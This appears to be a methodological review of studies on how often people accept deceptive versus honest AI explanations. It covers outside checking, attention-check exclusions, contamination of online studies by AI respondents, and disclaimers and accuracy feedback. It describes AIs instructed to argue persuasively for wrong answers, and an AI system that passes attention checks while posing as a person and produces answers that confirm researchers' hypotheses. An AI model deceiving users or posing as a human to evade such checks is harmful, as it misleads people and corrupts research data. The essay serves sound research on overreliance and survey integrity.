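A ban on searching is only useful if participants follow it. Palod and colleagues assume that nobody used outside tools, and list this assumption among their limitations. Their bonus gave participants a reason to paste the problems into another chatbot, but few seem to have done so successfully, since participants who saw only the answer judged it correctly 53.8% of the time. If everyone who didn't look things up was guessing, successful lookups could account for only about 8% of the judgements.

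In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on advice from AI. They told participants not to use outside sources such as Google or textbooks. At the end they asked participants whether they had done so, and said the answer would not affect their compensation. One of 140 participants admitted it in the first experiment, 3 of 144 in the second, at least 17 of 486 in the third and 4 of 401 in the fourth, or about 2% overall.

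These are minimum figures, because people who broke a rule may prefer not to say so, even when there is no penalty for admitting it. The psychology undergraduates in the first three samples may have worried about what the researchers would think, and the Prolific workers in the fourth about their record on the platform. Some participants may also not have thought of a chatbot as an outside source, since the examples were Google and textbooks.

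Accuracy again provides a rough check. Before receiving any advice, participants in the first two experiments answered 49% of 30 two-option questions correctly. An earlier group of students, recruited to test the questions, got 47% right. If that earlier group looked nothing up and every lookup succeeded, the two-point difference would correspond to lookups on about 4% of answers. Undisclosed searching could still be common on questions that are easier to look up, or in studies that pay well for correct answers. Researchers could measure it better by recording when participants leave the page, or by including a few questions so obscure that a correct answer almost certainly came from an outside source.

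If only a few per cent of participants secretly look things up, the results describe people without access to other sources fairly well. That makes it more important to know what would happen if people had access.

### How much checking it takes

An invented example shows how sensitive the comparison between deceptive and honest explanations is to checking. Suppose that, without checking, 60% of people accept a deceptive explanation and 50% accept an honest one. Suppose also that people effectively check a share *x* of cases, which means that they find the truth and adopt it. In those cases they reject every deceptive explanation and accept every honest one. In all other cases they behave as before. Then

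acceptance of deceptive explanations = 0.6(1 − *x*)

acceptance of honest explanations = 0.5(1 − *x*) + *x*

| Share effectively checked | Deceptive | Honest | Difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 50% | +10 points | 55% |
| 5% | 57% | 52.5% | +4.5 points | 54.75% |
| 9.1% | 54.5% | 54.5% | 0 | 54.5% |
| 30% | 42% | 65% | −23 points | 53.5% |

The ranking reverses once *x* exceeds one eleventh, or about 9%. For any starting rates *d* and *h*, where deceptive explanations begin ahead, the break-even point is

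*x* = (*d* − *h*) / (1 + *d* − *h*)

A little checking is enough to remove a 10-point lead for deceptive explanations because it lowers their acceptance and raises acceptance of honest ones. These opposite changes nearly cancel out in the average. At 30% checking, average acceptance has fallen by only 1.5 points, although the difference between the two kinds of explanation has shifted by 33.

The example assumes that people who check would otherwise have behaved like everyone else, but sceptics may do most of the checking. If the 30% who checked would all have rejected either kind of explanation, acceptance of deceptive explanations would stay at 60% and acceptance of honest ones would rise to 80%. The ranking would still reverse, but this time because checking had persuaded sceptics to accept honest explanations. Checking would make no difference if everyone who checked would have judged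 both kinds correctly anyway.

The assumption that checking always reveals the truth is a more serious problem. Suppose people check 30% of cases and reach the right answer in a share *q* of those, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Honest explanations overtake deceptive ones only if *q* is above about 62%. If people who check are right only half the time, checking narrows the gap but never reverses it, however often they check.

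### How often people check

The best-known figures on real behaviour come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025. Pew analysed the browsing records of 900 American adults who had installed tracking software. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, and about 18% of these produced an AI-generated summary above the usual results. Most of the summaries cited at least three sources. Users clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to a page with a summary.

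They clicked on an ordinary search result in another 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits with a summary and 16% of visits without one. The summaries may not have caused these differences, because Google shows them more often for long searches and for questions, and some of those questions may have needed no further reading. According to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*, Google called the method flawed and the searches unrepresentative of its traffic.

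The 1% and the 8% measure *x* only indirectly. People may click on a source out of curiosity rather than doubt, or misread it, while some who don't click may already know the answer or check it elsewhere later. Pew would have missed those later checks because it counted only the next page each person visited. If every click on any result were an effective check, *x* would be 9%, close to the break-even point in the invented example. If only clicks on the summary's own sources counted, *x* would be 1%, and deceptive explanations would keep a lead of almost 9 points. But these are averages over every kind of search, and people presumably check more when an answer surprises them or when a mistake would have serious consequences.

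Search summaries also differ from chatbots, which may not give links unless the user asks for them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each. Participants could ask ChatGPT anything and open any link it gave them, but the researchers asked them not to run their own searches. ChatGPT gave links in only 17 of the 48 conversations, mainly because people seldom asked for them. When participants repeated the tasks after seeing examples of follow-up questions, it gave links in 30 of 47. People may therefore rarely check answers partly because they don't think to ask for links.

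Kim and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with 308 American adults on Prolific. Each person answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious assistant called Theta. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw right and wrong answers, with and without an explanation, and with and without links to three web pages. The researchers produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why each answer, right or wrong, was correct, so the explanations of wrong answers were deceptive.

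When links were available, participants clicked at least one link in 22% to 28% of cases, far more often than Google's users did. The researchers had told participants that they could click, and the only task was to find the right answer. Even so, 189 of the 308 never clicked, which the average click rates don't show, while 45 clicked every time they had links.

Participants also took longer when they clicked, averaging 2.11 minutes on those questions and 1.08 minutes on questions where they had links but ignored them. They received flat pay, so the extra time didn't increase their earnings.

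### What people find

Searching online can make people more likely to believe false claims. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments on searching online to evaluate news. According to Scimex's summary for general readers, *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*, 3,006 people rated recent news stories, and those the researchers encouraged to search were 19% more likely to rate false claims as true. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of people who didn't search believed a false story, about 36% of those encouraged to search would believe it.

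Aslett and colleagues found this effect mainly among people whose search engines returned lower-quality information. The stories were recent, which probably made the problem worse, because unreliable outlets may repeat a false claim before reliable ones have examined it. They also found that searching increased belief in true news from low-quality sources, but the evidence for true news from mainstream sources was inconsistent. When searching makes people believe both true and false stories more, it doesn't necessarily help them tell the two apart.

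Other evidence suggests that looking things up can make people less likely to believe misinformation. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, a study of how people verify what they have watched, 104 participants rated misleading videos before and after searching the internet. Their average credibility rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The participants found the videos fairly unconvincing from the start, which may have led them to search for criticism. They also rated the videos twice, so some may have lowered their ratings because they thought the researchers expected it.

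Both studies suggest that the topic determines how much a search can help, though neither involved an AI's explanation. The population of Brazil is easy to look up, and reliable sources agree on it, but a rumour that began this morning is much harder to check. If an AI invents supporting details, a search for them may turn up nothing. That could warn a careful reader, but someone in a hurry could ignore it.

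Good sources don't guarantee correct answers either. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the links led to real, relevant pages that tended to be accurate. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked still answered incorrectly 63% of the time, compared with about 76% for those who had links and didn't click. When Theta was right, participants answered correctly 81.7% of the time if they clicked and 74.8% if they didn't. Clicking may not have caused these differences, because participants chose whether to click, and more careful people may have both clicked more often and reasoned better.

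Three of the twelve explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so some of this difference could come from the questions. The result suggests that people can catch some deceptive explanations without an outside source, although participants shown a contradiction still agreed with the wrong answer most of the time.

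### Links beside a deceptive explanation

Kim and colleagues randomly assigned the links, so comparing answers with and without them avoids bias from who chose to click. The table shows how often participants' final answers agreed with Theta's.

| | Theta wrong | Theta right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 78.2% | 67.2% | +11.0 points |
| Answer with links | 68.2% | 73.4% | −5.2 points |
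| Answer with explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% | +4.6 points |
| Answer with explanation and links | 76.9% | 79.9% | −3.0 points |

Without links, participants agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the false answers seemed more plausible. With links, participants agreed with right answers more often than with wrong ones.

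When there was an explanation, the results fit the arithmetic of checking surprisingly well. Agreement with wrong answers fell from 82.8% to 76.9%, which implies that participants effectively checked about 7% of cases. Agreement with right answers rose from 78.2% to 79.9%, which implies about 8%. Both rates are above 4.4%, the break-even point for a gap of 4.6 points. Participants clicked in 22% to 25% of these cases, so only about one click in three seems to have been an effective check.

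The match is partly luck, because links can also affect people who never click them. Some participants wrote that links made an answer more credible, which would raise agreement with both right and wrong answers. The gaps of 4.6 and 3.0 points are also small for a sample of this size. The evidence is stronger for answers without an explanation, where links affected agreement with right and wrong answers significantly differently (p = 0.002).

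Links look less helpful when we compare the rows with and without an explanation, which shows how much the explanation added to the bare answer. Without links, a deceptive explanation raised agreement by 4.6 points and an honest one by 11.0. With links, the increases were 8.7 and 6.5 points. By this measure, links shifted the advantage to deceptive explanations, even though links made people less likely to accept wrong answers overall.

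This could happen if a fluent explanation makes checking seem unnecessary. Links reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points when there was no explanation and by 6 when there was one. Participants also clicked slightly less often when they had an explanation. Neither pattern is firmly established. The difference in clicking was only marginally significant (p = 0.086), and Kim and colleagues found no significant three-way interaction between explanations, links and whether Theta was right. If these patterns are real, an experiment that bars all outside sources would overstate how many people accept deceptive explanations but understate how much the explanations increase agreement with wrong answers.

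Kim and colleagues randomized links, not access to search. Liu and colleagues also used AIs that argued for false answers, as did Jones and colleagues, but both teams told everyone not to search, so their results can't show what searching would have changed. We can't assume that searching has the same effect as links, because Theta's links put three relevant pages one click away, whereas a person searching alone has to think of a query and choose among results of uneven quality. That person can also keep looking if the first page doesn't settle the question, or ask a second chatbot, neither of which Kim and colleagues allowed.

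## Attention checks and who ends up in the sample

Researchers running online studies can't see whether participants are reading, and participants on flat pay earn the same whether or not they read the explanations. Experimenters therefore often include attention checks, which are questions with an obvious or instructed answer, and drop people who get them wrong. The remaining participants may read more carefully than they or other people would outside the study. They also come from a fairly narrow pool of students and online workers, and researchers now have to consider whether some of them are bots.

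### How the checks work

The most explicit kind of attention check is an instruction to choose a particular option. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated true and false answers from an AI. At two random points, they were instructed to select "Completely agree". The researchers excluded one other person for failing.

Very easy questions are a less conspicuous attention check. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants answered 30 difficult reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and answered those five again. The researchers hid three easy items among the first 30 questions. One was how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", with 2 and 3 as answer choices. They also set a minimum time, excluding anyone who averaged less than five seconds per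 question.

Such rules can be stricter than they look. In the first of these experiments, participants got 96% of the easy items right, but Jones and colleagues excluded 14 of the 140 for missing at least one. That accuracy means 15 to 18 wrong answers in total, so at least ten of the 14 missed only one item. Someone who misread one of the 33 questions may have read the other 32 properly.

### Before or after the AI's message

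If researchers remove people who fail an attention check before the AI's message appears, the comparison between groups is still fair, because everyone has seen the same things up to that point. But the result applies only to people who pass the check.

Removing people who fail a check given after the message can distort the comparison, because the message may affect who fails. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres describe this problem in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment* (2018). Suppose, as an invented example, that 40% of careful people and 90% of careless people accept a wrong verdict, whether or not they see an explanation. A long explanation bores the careless people, so more of them fail a check that comes after it.

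| | Bare verdict | Verdict with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Careful people | 80 | 80 |
| Careless people | 20 | 20 |
| Acceptance, everyone | 50% | 50% |
| Careless people who fail the later check | 10 | 20 |
| Acceptance after exclusions | 46% | 40% |

The explanation changed nobody's answer, yet after the exclusions it seems to have made people more sceptical.

Danry and colleagues avoided this problem by checking attention before the headline task. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided it too, because they applied their easy items and time limit to the questions before the conversations. But they also excluded people who admitted at the end that they had consulted outside sources. Participants who suspected that the AI was misleading them had the most reason to consult such sources, so this rule could disproportionately remove sceptics from the groups with a misleading AI. It excluded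 only about 2% of participants, which limits any resulting bias.

### What a few exclusions can change

| | Participants | Excluded | Failed checks | Outside sources | Too fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danry and colleagues | 596, Prolific | 7 (1.2%) | 7 | | |
| Jones and colleagues, Experiment 1 | 140 students | 17 (12.1%) | 14 | 1 | 2 |
| Experiment 2 | 144 students | 16 (11.1%) | 5 | 3 | 8 |
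| Experiment 3 | 486 students | 65 (13.4%) | 31 | 17 | 17 |
| Experiment 4 | 401, Prolific | 15 (3.7%) | 6 | 4 | 5 |

(For Experiment 3, Jones and colleagues report keeping 420 people, one fewer than these figures imply.)

The share of people excluded limits how much they could have changed the result. Let *e* be that share, *r* the acceptance rate among the people who stayed and *u* the rate the excluded people would have had. Then

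acceptance in the whole sample = (1 − *e*)*r* + *eu*

Excluding people can change the measured acceptance rate by at most the percentage of people excluded. If researchers exclude 5% of people and 60% of the rest accept the AI's answer, the rate for everyone would be between 57%, if none of the excluded people accept it, and 62%, if all of them do.

The seven people excluded from the headline experiment could have changed its result only slightly. Adding a deceptive explanation to a wrong verdict moved belief by about a quarter of a point on a slider from 1 to 5. An explanation can't move anyone by more than four points on that scale, so including the excluded people would have put the average shift between 0.20 and 0.29. Exclusions could have mattered more in the student experiments. In Experiment 3, the AI argued against the correct answer each participant was most confident in. In one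 group, whose AI had argued for wrong answers throughout and who never learned the correct ones, 48% switched to the wrong answer. If the exclusion rate in that group matched the overall rate of 13.4%, the share including excluded participants could be anywhere from 42% to 55%.

Exclusions can change a difference between two rates slightly more than they can change a single rate. Suppose that people who passed the checks accepted deceptive explanations 10 points more often than honest ones. If researchers excluded 5% of participants, the difference for everyone could be between 4.5 and 14.5 points. The ranking could reverse if they excluded more than about 9%, the same break-even point as for looking things up. At that point, a reversal would require the excluded people to reject every deceptive explanation and accept every honest one, which is unlikely for people who failed an attention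 check. If they instead ignored the AI or accepted whatever it told them, they would treat both kinds alike, and with 5% excluded the difference would fall only to 9.5 points.

This limit covers only the people the researchers counted. Nahar and colleagues used Prolific's own controls to reject submissions that were unusually fast or possibly written by an AI, so the one participant who failed doesn't show how many careless people started the study. The limit also leaves out people who would never sign up for a study, and any effect that a check has on the people who pass it.

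### Careful readers and careless ones

Attention checks may make deference look too low. They remove careless people, and they may warn the others that the study contains traps. In Hauser and Schwarz's *It's a Trap!* (2015), people who completed an attention check before a set of trick questions reasoned more carefully about them than people who completed it afterwards. Their tasks did not involve AI, but a participant who has just spotted one trick could well examine the AI's next explanation more closely. This added caution could affect the whole sample, unlike the loss of a few careless people.

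Removing careless participants probably matters less. In their first three experiments, Jones and colleagues measured need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. People who scored one standard deviation higher were 3.9 percentage points less likely to adopt the AI's answer. If the 13.4% of participants excluded from Experiment 3 had scored two standard deviations below the rest, they would have accepted the AI's answer about 8 points more often, and including them would have raised overall acceptance by about one point. This is only a rough guide, because need for cognition is not a measure of attention.

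The opposite argument is that careless people are hard to persuade because they never take in the explanation. The headline experiment makes this more likely, because inattentive participants could leave the second slider where it started. They would lower average deference, so removing them would make it look too high.

How much a careless reader misses depends on how much of the persuasion comes from the explanation. In Experiment 3, Jones and colleagues gave some participants a one-line hint with the AI's answer but no reasons. On the final question, 17% of them adopted the AI's answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. A reader who noticed only the answer would presumably behave more like the first group. With the headlines, by contrast, the bare verdict produced most of the change in belief, so a participant who read "This is FALSE" and skipped the rest would still have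 felt most of the effect. One plausible reason for the difference is that the participants in Experiment 3 started out 95% confident on average, and people with a firm view need reasons to abandon it.

Participants who engaged more were not more likely to be persuaded either. In Experiments 3 and 4, the number of messages in a conversation was unrelated to whether the participant adopted the AI's answer. In Experiment 2, longer conversations were associated with slightly less persuasion (p = 0.049). But participants who resisted the AI could have had longer conversations because they resisted, so these correlations don't show that attention has no effect.

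On this evidence, losing careless participants could shift the results slightly in either direction. The warning effect could be larger. Researchers could measure it by placing the check before the AI's messages for half of the participants and after them for the other half, then keeping everyone in the analysis.

### Students, online workers and experts

Nearly all the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed relied on lay people or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. The studies had about 309 participants on average. In 45% of them, the task had nothing to do with the participants' expertise. About half of the papers acknowledged recruiting lay people as a limitation.

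The students in Experiment 3 were 21 years old on average and 81% were women, while Danry and colleagues' participants averaged 39 and were evenly split. Even so, students and Prolific workers deferred to the AI at similar rates in the closest comparison that Jones and colleagues' data allow. It covers first conversations in which an AI that was right half the time disagreed with participants on a question they felt sure about. In these conversations, 77% of the students in Experiment 1 and 74% of the Prolific workers in Experiment 4 adopted the AI's answer. These figures rest on a few dozen conversations, and the Prolific workers talked to a newer model, so they rule out only a very large difference between the groups.

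Many online workers already use AI regularly. In Nahar and colleagues' sample, 73% used AI tools at least a few times a week, and 39% called their AI expertise advanced. This weakens the objection that participants defer to AI because it is new to them. Nor is there evidence that experienced users defer more in Costello and colleagues' conspiracy studies, where more frequent AI use correlated with smaller changes in belief.

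The evidence on experts is more indirect because none of the experiments on deceptive explanations described so far recruited people for their knowledge of the subject. The closest evidence comes from Jones and colleagues' pooled results. The table shows their statistical model's estimates of how often a participant would adopt the AI's answer when it differed from the participant's own.

| Participant's confidence | Participant right, AI's explanation deceptive | Participant wrong, AI's explanation honest |
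|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 83% |
| 90% | 60% | 77% |

Deceptive and honest explanations worked about equally well on people who were unsure, but deceptive ones did 17 points worse on people who were confident. Experts should more often be both confident and right about their own subject, so a sample of experts would probably show less overreliance and a larger advantage for honest explanations. However, this analysis was exploratory, and being confident about one physics question is very different from being an expert in physics. Raees and Papangelis also list domain knowledge among the factors that reduce appropriate reliance (accepting an AI's correct advice and rejecting its wrong advice), though they base this on a single study.

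Whether lay samples are a weakness depends on the setting. People often ask chatbots about things they don't know, and an engineer asking about vaccines is a lay person on that subject. Crowd workers can represent such users reasonably well, but they are a poor stand-in for a doctor or an accountant who uses an AI on familiar cases all day.

Personality can matter as well as knowledge. Nahar and colleagues measured need for cognitive closure, a preference for definite answers over uncertainty. Participants one standard deviation below average on this trait rated the AI's true answers 0.93 points more accurate than its false ones on a five-point scale. For those one standard deviation above average, the gap was 0.72 points. Participants rated accuracy and did not choose answers of their own, so these results don't measure deference. But they suggest that two samples with equal knowledge could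 differ in how well they tell honest explanations from deceptive ones.

### Participants who may not be people

*How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed attention checks to catch human error, and these checks don't catch a capable AI. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI system that answers surveys while posing as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. Researchers can therefore no longer treat a very low failure rate as evidence that respondents are attentive humans.

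Critics accept that an AI can complete a survey but dispute how often this happens. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood failed to distinguish between a person who gets help from a chatbot, an AI that someone sends to a single survey, and an AI that maintains its own account on a survey platform. They argue that the last is much harder because platforms such as Prolific track identities, devices and behaviour across studies, and that Westwood did not test his system against such tracking. One of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

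Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a preprint in which Andrew Gordon of Prolific and colleagues found probable AI text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the work and built the detection tool, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the tool.

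In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026), university researchers Zhang, Walatka and colleagues first tried 12 tests on 211 people who took the survey in person and on several AI agents, which can operate a web browser by themselves. Five tests distinguished the people from the agents well, but an ordinary attention check was not one of them. The share of respondents flagged by at least one of the five was 2.4% in person, 6.0% on Prolific and 41.0% on a panel that drew on Mechanical Turk. The Prolific figure did not differ significantly from the in-person one. Some of the flagged respondents were probably people who had pasted in text.

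One agent escaped detection every time. Its designer knew the tests in advance, and it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody would use it to make money. Such an agent could still become profitable, because running costs may fall and some experiments pay far more. Jones and colleagues paid their Prolific participants $11 for a session of about 40 minutes, although an agent would also have to run for longer to complete it.

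For a study of deference, AI respondents can be treated in the same way as excluded participants, except that they are still in the data. If a share *c* of the responses comes from AI and the observed acceptance rate is *R*, the rate among humans lies between (*R* − *c*)/(1 − *c*) and *R*/(1 − *c*). With an observed rate of 60%, this gives:

| Share of AI responses | Possible acceptance among humans |
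|---|---|
| 1% | 59.6% to 60.6% |
| 6% | 57.4% to 63.8% |
| 16% | 52.4% to 71.4% |
| 41% | 32.2% to 100% |

At 6% the study still says something useful about people, but at 41% it says almost nothing.

It is hard to guess which way AI respondents would skew the results. An AI that answered accurately would reject deceptive explanations and accept honest ones, making people look more discerning than they are. But Westwood's system adjusted its apparent knowledge to the person it was imitating. It identified 95.5% of US state capitals when posing as a postgraduate and 30.0% when posing as someone who hadn't finished high school. It could also infer a researcher's hypothesis and produce answers that confirmed it, which would create an artificial demand effect. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, warn that AI respondents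 may react differently to different experimental conditions. If so, besides adding noise, they could create or hide a difference between deceptive and honest explanations.

People who use a chatbot for part of a study are probably more common than fully automated participants. In a pilot study on Prolific, Rilla and colleagues found that 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. They also cite research in which up to 24% of crowd workers used a language model after researchers asked them not to. Using a chatbot is more tempting for writing tasks than for sliders. In an experiment on deceptive explanations, participants who consulted a second chatbot would often get the correct answer, so the study would underestimate how much people defer to an AI when they have no other to consult.

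Fraud by human participants is an older problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports Litman's finding that many apparent bots were people in other countries who spoke little English and answered surveys for money. Such participants might understand the word "false" in a verdict but not the explanation after it, which would lead a study to underestimate the effect of explanations.

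The headline experiment is unlikely to contain many automated participants, because Danry and colleagues had posted its data by July 2023, before browser agents were in wide use. The risk is greater in the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, which they ran on Prolific with GPT-5, a model from August 2025. Participants in that experiment ended up with the AI's assigned answer after 83% of their conversations with the AI. If 6% of those conversations had involved an automated participant, the rate among humans would have been between 82% and 88%.

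## What participants are told and learn about the AI's reliability

The AI in the headline experiment was wrong half the time, but participants didn't know that. If they had, they would have had little reason to accept its judgment of whether a headline was true. How much people defer to an AI presumably depends on how reliable they think it is, and they can form that belief in several ways.

Researchers can tell participants how often the AI is right or whether it may mislead them (stated reliability), and participants can also learn from feedback on whether the AI's earlier answers were correct. An accuracy figure such as "95% correct" gives people something to compare with their own ability. A general disclaimer such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" doesn't, because it applies equally to an AI that errs once in a thousand answers and to one that errs in every second answer. A warning that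 the AI may be trying to mislead people gives them reason not to be reassured by a convincing explanation. An accidental error may come with a weak argument, but an AI instructed to deceive will produce whatever argument seems likely to work.

### Accuracy figures

Much of the early research concerned systems that made predictions without giving reasons for them. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ran large randomized experiments in which lay people made predictions with a model's help. They varied the model's stated accuracy (its reported performance on data held back for testing) and its observed accuracy (how often participants saw it get things right). Both affected how often people changed their predictions to match the model's and how much they said they trusted it. The effect of stated accuracy could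 also depend on observed accuracy. *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022) describes earlier evidence that telling people a system is accurate increases their reliance on it up to a point, but less than seeing it make correct recommendations does.

Telling people a figure for the AI's accuracy should matter most when they can't see how well it is doing. Participants in experiments on deceptive explanations usually can't, so one sentence about accuracy in the instructions could change the results considerably.

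Later researchers looked for better ways to convey accuracy. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) examines a model's confidence alongside its stated and observed accuracy. In 2023, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju used analogies to explain an accuracy figure, but the analogies did not lead people to rely on the system more appropriately.

An overall figure also doesn't show which answers are wrong, though a probability for each answer might. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants did a visual reasoning task with the help of an AI's predictions. When the AI was wrong, those who saw its predicted probability recovered from the error 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for those who saw an explanation from a language model. They also agreed with fewer of its correct predictions, 75.8% compared with 84.2%. The probability replaced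 the explanation, so part of the gap could come from explanations making people more deferential. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the kinds of support.

### Disclaimers, training and warnings

The best-known disclaimer is ChatGPT's. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three cases, each written to fit two diagnoses. After choosing one, students read an explanation attributed to ChatGPT of why the other was correct. In half of the trial, they also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

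Kıyak and colleagues conclude that the students already gave ChatGPT so little credence that a warning could hardly reduce it. They cite the students' average "weight of advice", the fraction of the distance to the advice that they moved, which was 0.15, half the average in earlier research. But with only two diagnoses to choose from, a student could move either all the way or not at all, so the 0.15 is just the share who switched. It is not very comparable with results from studies where people can adjust a numerical estimate part of the way.

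The trial is also less conclusive than its title suggests. The 95% confidence interval for its odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could plausibly have cut switching from 15% to about 8% or raised it to about 32%. Because both diagnoses were defensible, switching wasn't an error, and the trial therefore measured deference but not overreliance.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports a more favourable result. On questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, a permanent disclaimer was the only intervention that significantly improved appropriate reliance, making people less likely to follow bad advice and more likely to follow good advice. Highlighting uncertain passages and leaving the AI's answer implicit also made people rely less on bad advice, but seemed to make them rely less on good advice too. On a second task, no intervention improved appropriate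 reliance overall. The disclaimer may have helped on the LSAT questions because people can solve them by reading more carefully, whereas a medical student can't find a single right answer to a case that has two.

*The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that disclaimers create overconfidence. It adds little evidence, because its 52 respondents were mostly young and highly educated, they rated their own trust, and the study did not measure whether they had read the disclaimers.

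If a standard disclaimer hardly affects deference, experiments without one may still represent ordinary use fairly well. Ordinary use may also be getting closer to those experiments, at least for medical questions, because AI companies have stopped including such warnings. O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* quotes Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the researchers behind the headline experiment, who expects this change to make people worry less about false medical advice and use chatbots more.

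A disclaimer can also fail because people already know the AI may be wrong and have other reasons to use it. Eight graduate students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) distrusted AI's answers but relied on them because the AI was always available and wouldn't judge them.

Explaining how language models work may do more to reduce reliance on bad answers than telling people that the models make mistakes. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), participants watched one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools for particular jobs, and the third presented them as companions. In the second of two studies, 604 participants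 then used a model's answers to look up facts. Those who had seen the machine video were less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers.

This effect is narrower and more useful than general distrust. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants saw no video and agreed with most wrong answers even when the explanation contradicted itself. But if a deceptive explanation is false and consistent, viewers of the machine video would have no contradiction to notice. Chen and colleagues also made the videos as alike as possible to isolate the message, and they acknowledge that this made the videos less like the messages people encounter elsewhere.

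Longer training does not fully protect people from flawed AI advice. In a trial summarized in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Its suggestions were error-free for some physicians and contained serious errors, inserted by the researchers, for others. About 70% of the participants consulted it, and the group with flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Every physician had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show how much the course helped.

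None of these trials warned participants that the AI might be trying to mislead them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch did disclose a campaign's aim to persuade, but they did not measure changes in belief. A direct test would show everyone the same deceptive and honest explanations, but first give some participants no notice, some a standard disclaimer, and others a statement that some explanations were written to mislead. If the warning reduced acceptance of both kinds by the same amount, it would make people more sceptical without making them better at telling the two apart.

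### An advisor with a track record

Jones and colleagues gave everyone the same mild warning and varied what people could learn from experience. They told participants that they would talk to "an advisor" that "may not always be correct", and to think critically about what it said. The consent form mentioned that the study involved some deception. The instructions for the conversations did not say that the advisor was an AI or that it had an assigned answer to defend.

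Each participant had five conversations with the advisor. In the first four, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The outcome was deference, meaning whether the participant then adopted the advisor's answer.

For the first four conversations, the researchers picked questions that participants had answered confidently, some correctly and some incorrectly. This made the advisor's record as noticeable as possible. Someone who is sure of an answer and then learns that the advisor was right to dispute it has a strong reason to respect the advisor.

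Participants saw the correct answer after each conversation in Experiment 1 but not in Experiment 2. Experiment 3 randomly assigned people to receive this feedback or not, which allows a fairer test of its effect than comparing two experiments run at different times. The AI was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in Experiment 4, where some participants talked to another person instead.

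The table shows how often people adopted the AI's answer in the final conversation, depending on its record in the first four.

| | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: feedback, unsure of own answer | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: no feedback, unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: feedback, confident and correct | 67% | | 21% |
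| Experiment 3: no feedback, confident and correct | 38% | | 48% |
| Experiment 4: feedback, confident | 90% | 55% | |

Without feedback, the AI's record had no significant effect on how much participants deferred to it, even when it had given four wrong answers in a row on questions about which they held firm views. With feedback, a bad record sharply reduced deference.

In Experiment 1, 61% of participants who had just seen the AI proved wrong four times still deferred to it on the final question. They had nearly guessed at that question, with an average confidence of 21%, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of people would have switched answers by chance. The AI was also right in about half of the final conversations, so the 61% measures deference in general rather than overreliance. Across all three groups, accuracy on the final question was 51% before the conversation and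 47% after it. In Experiment 3, where participants were 95% confident in a correct answer, only 21% gave it up for an AI that had been wrong four times, which was not significantly more than chance.

### What feedback does

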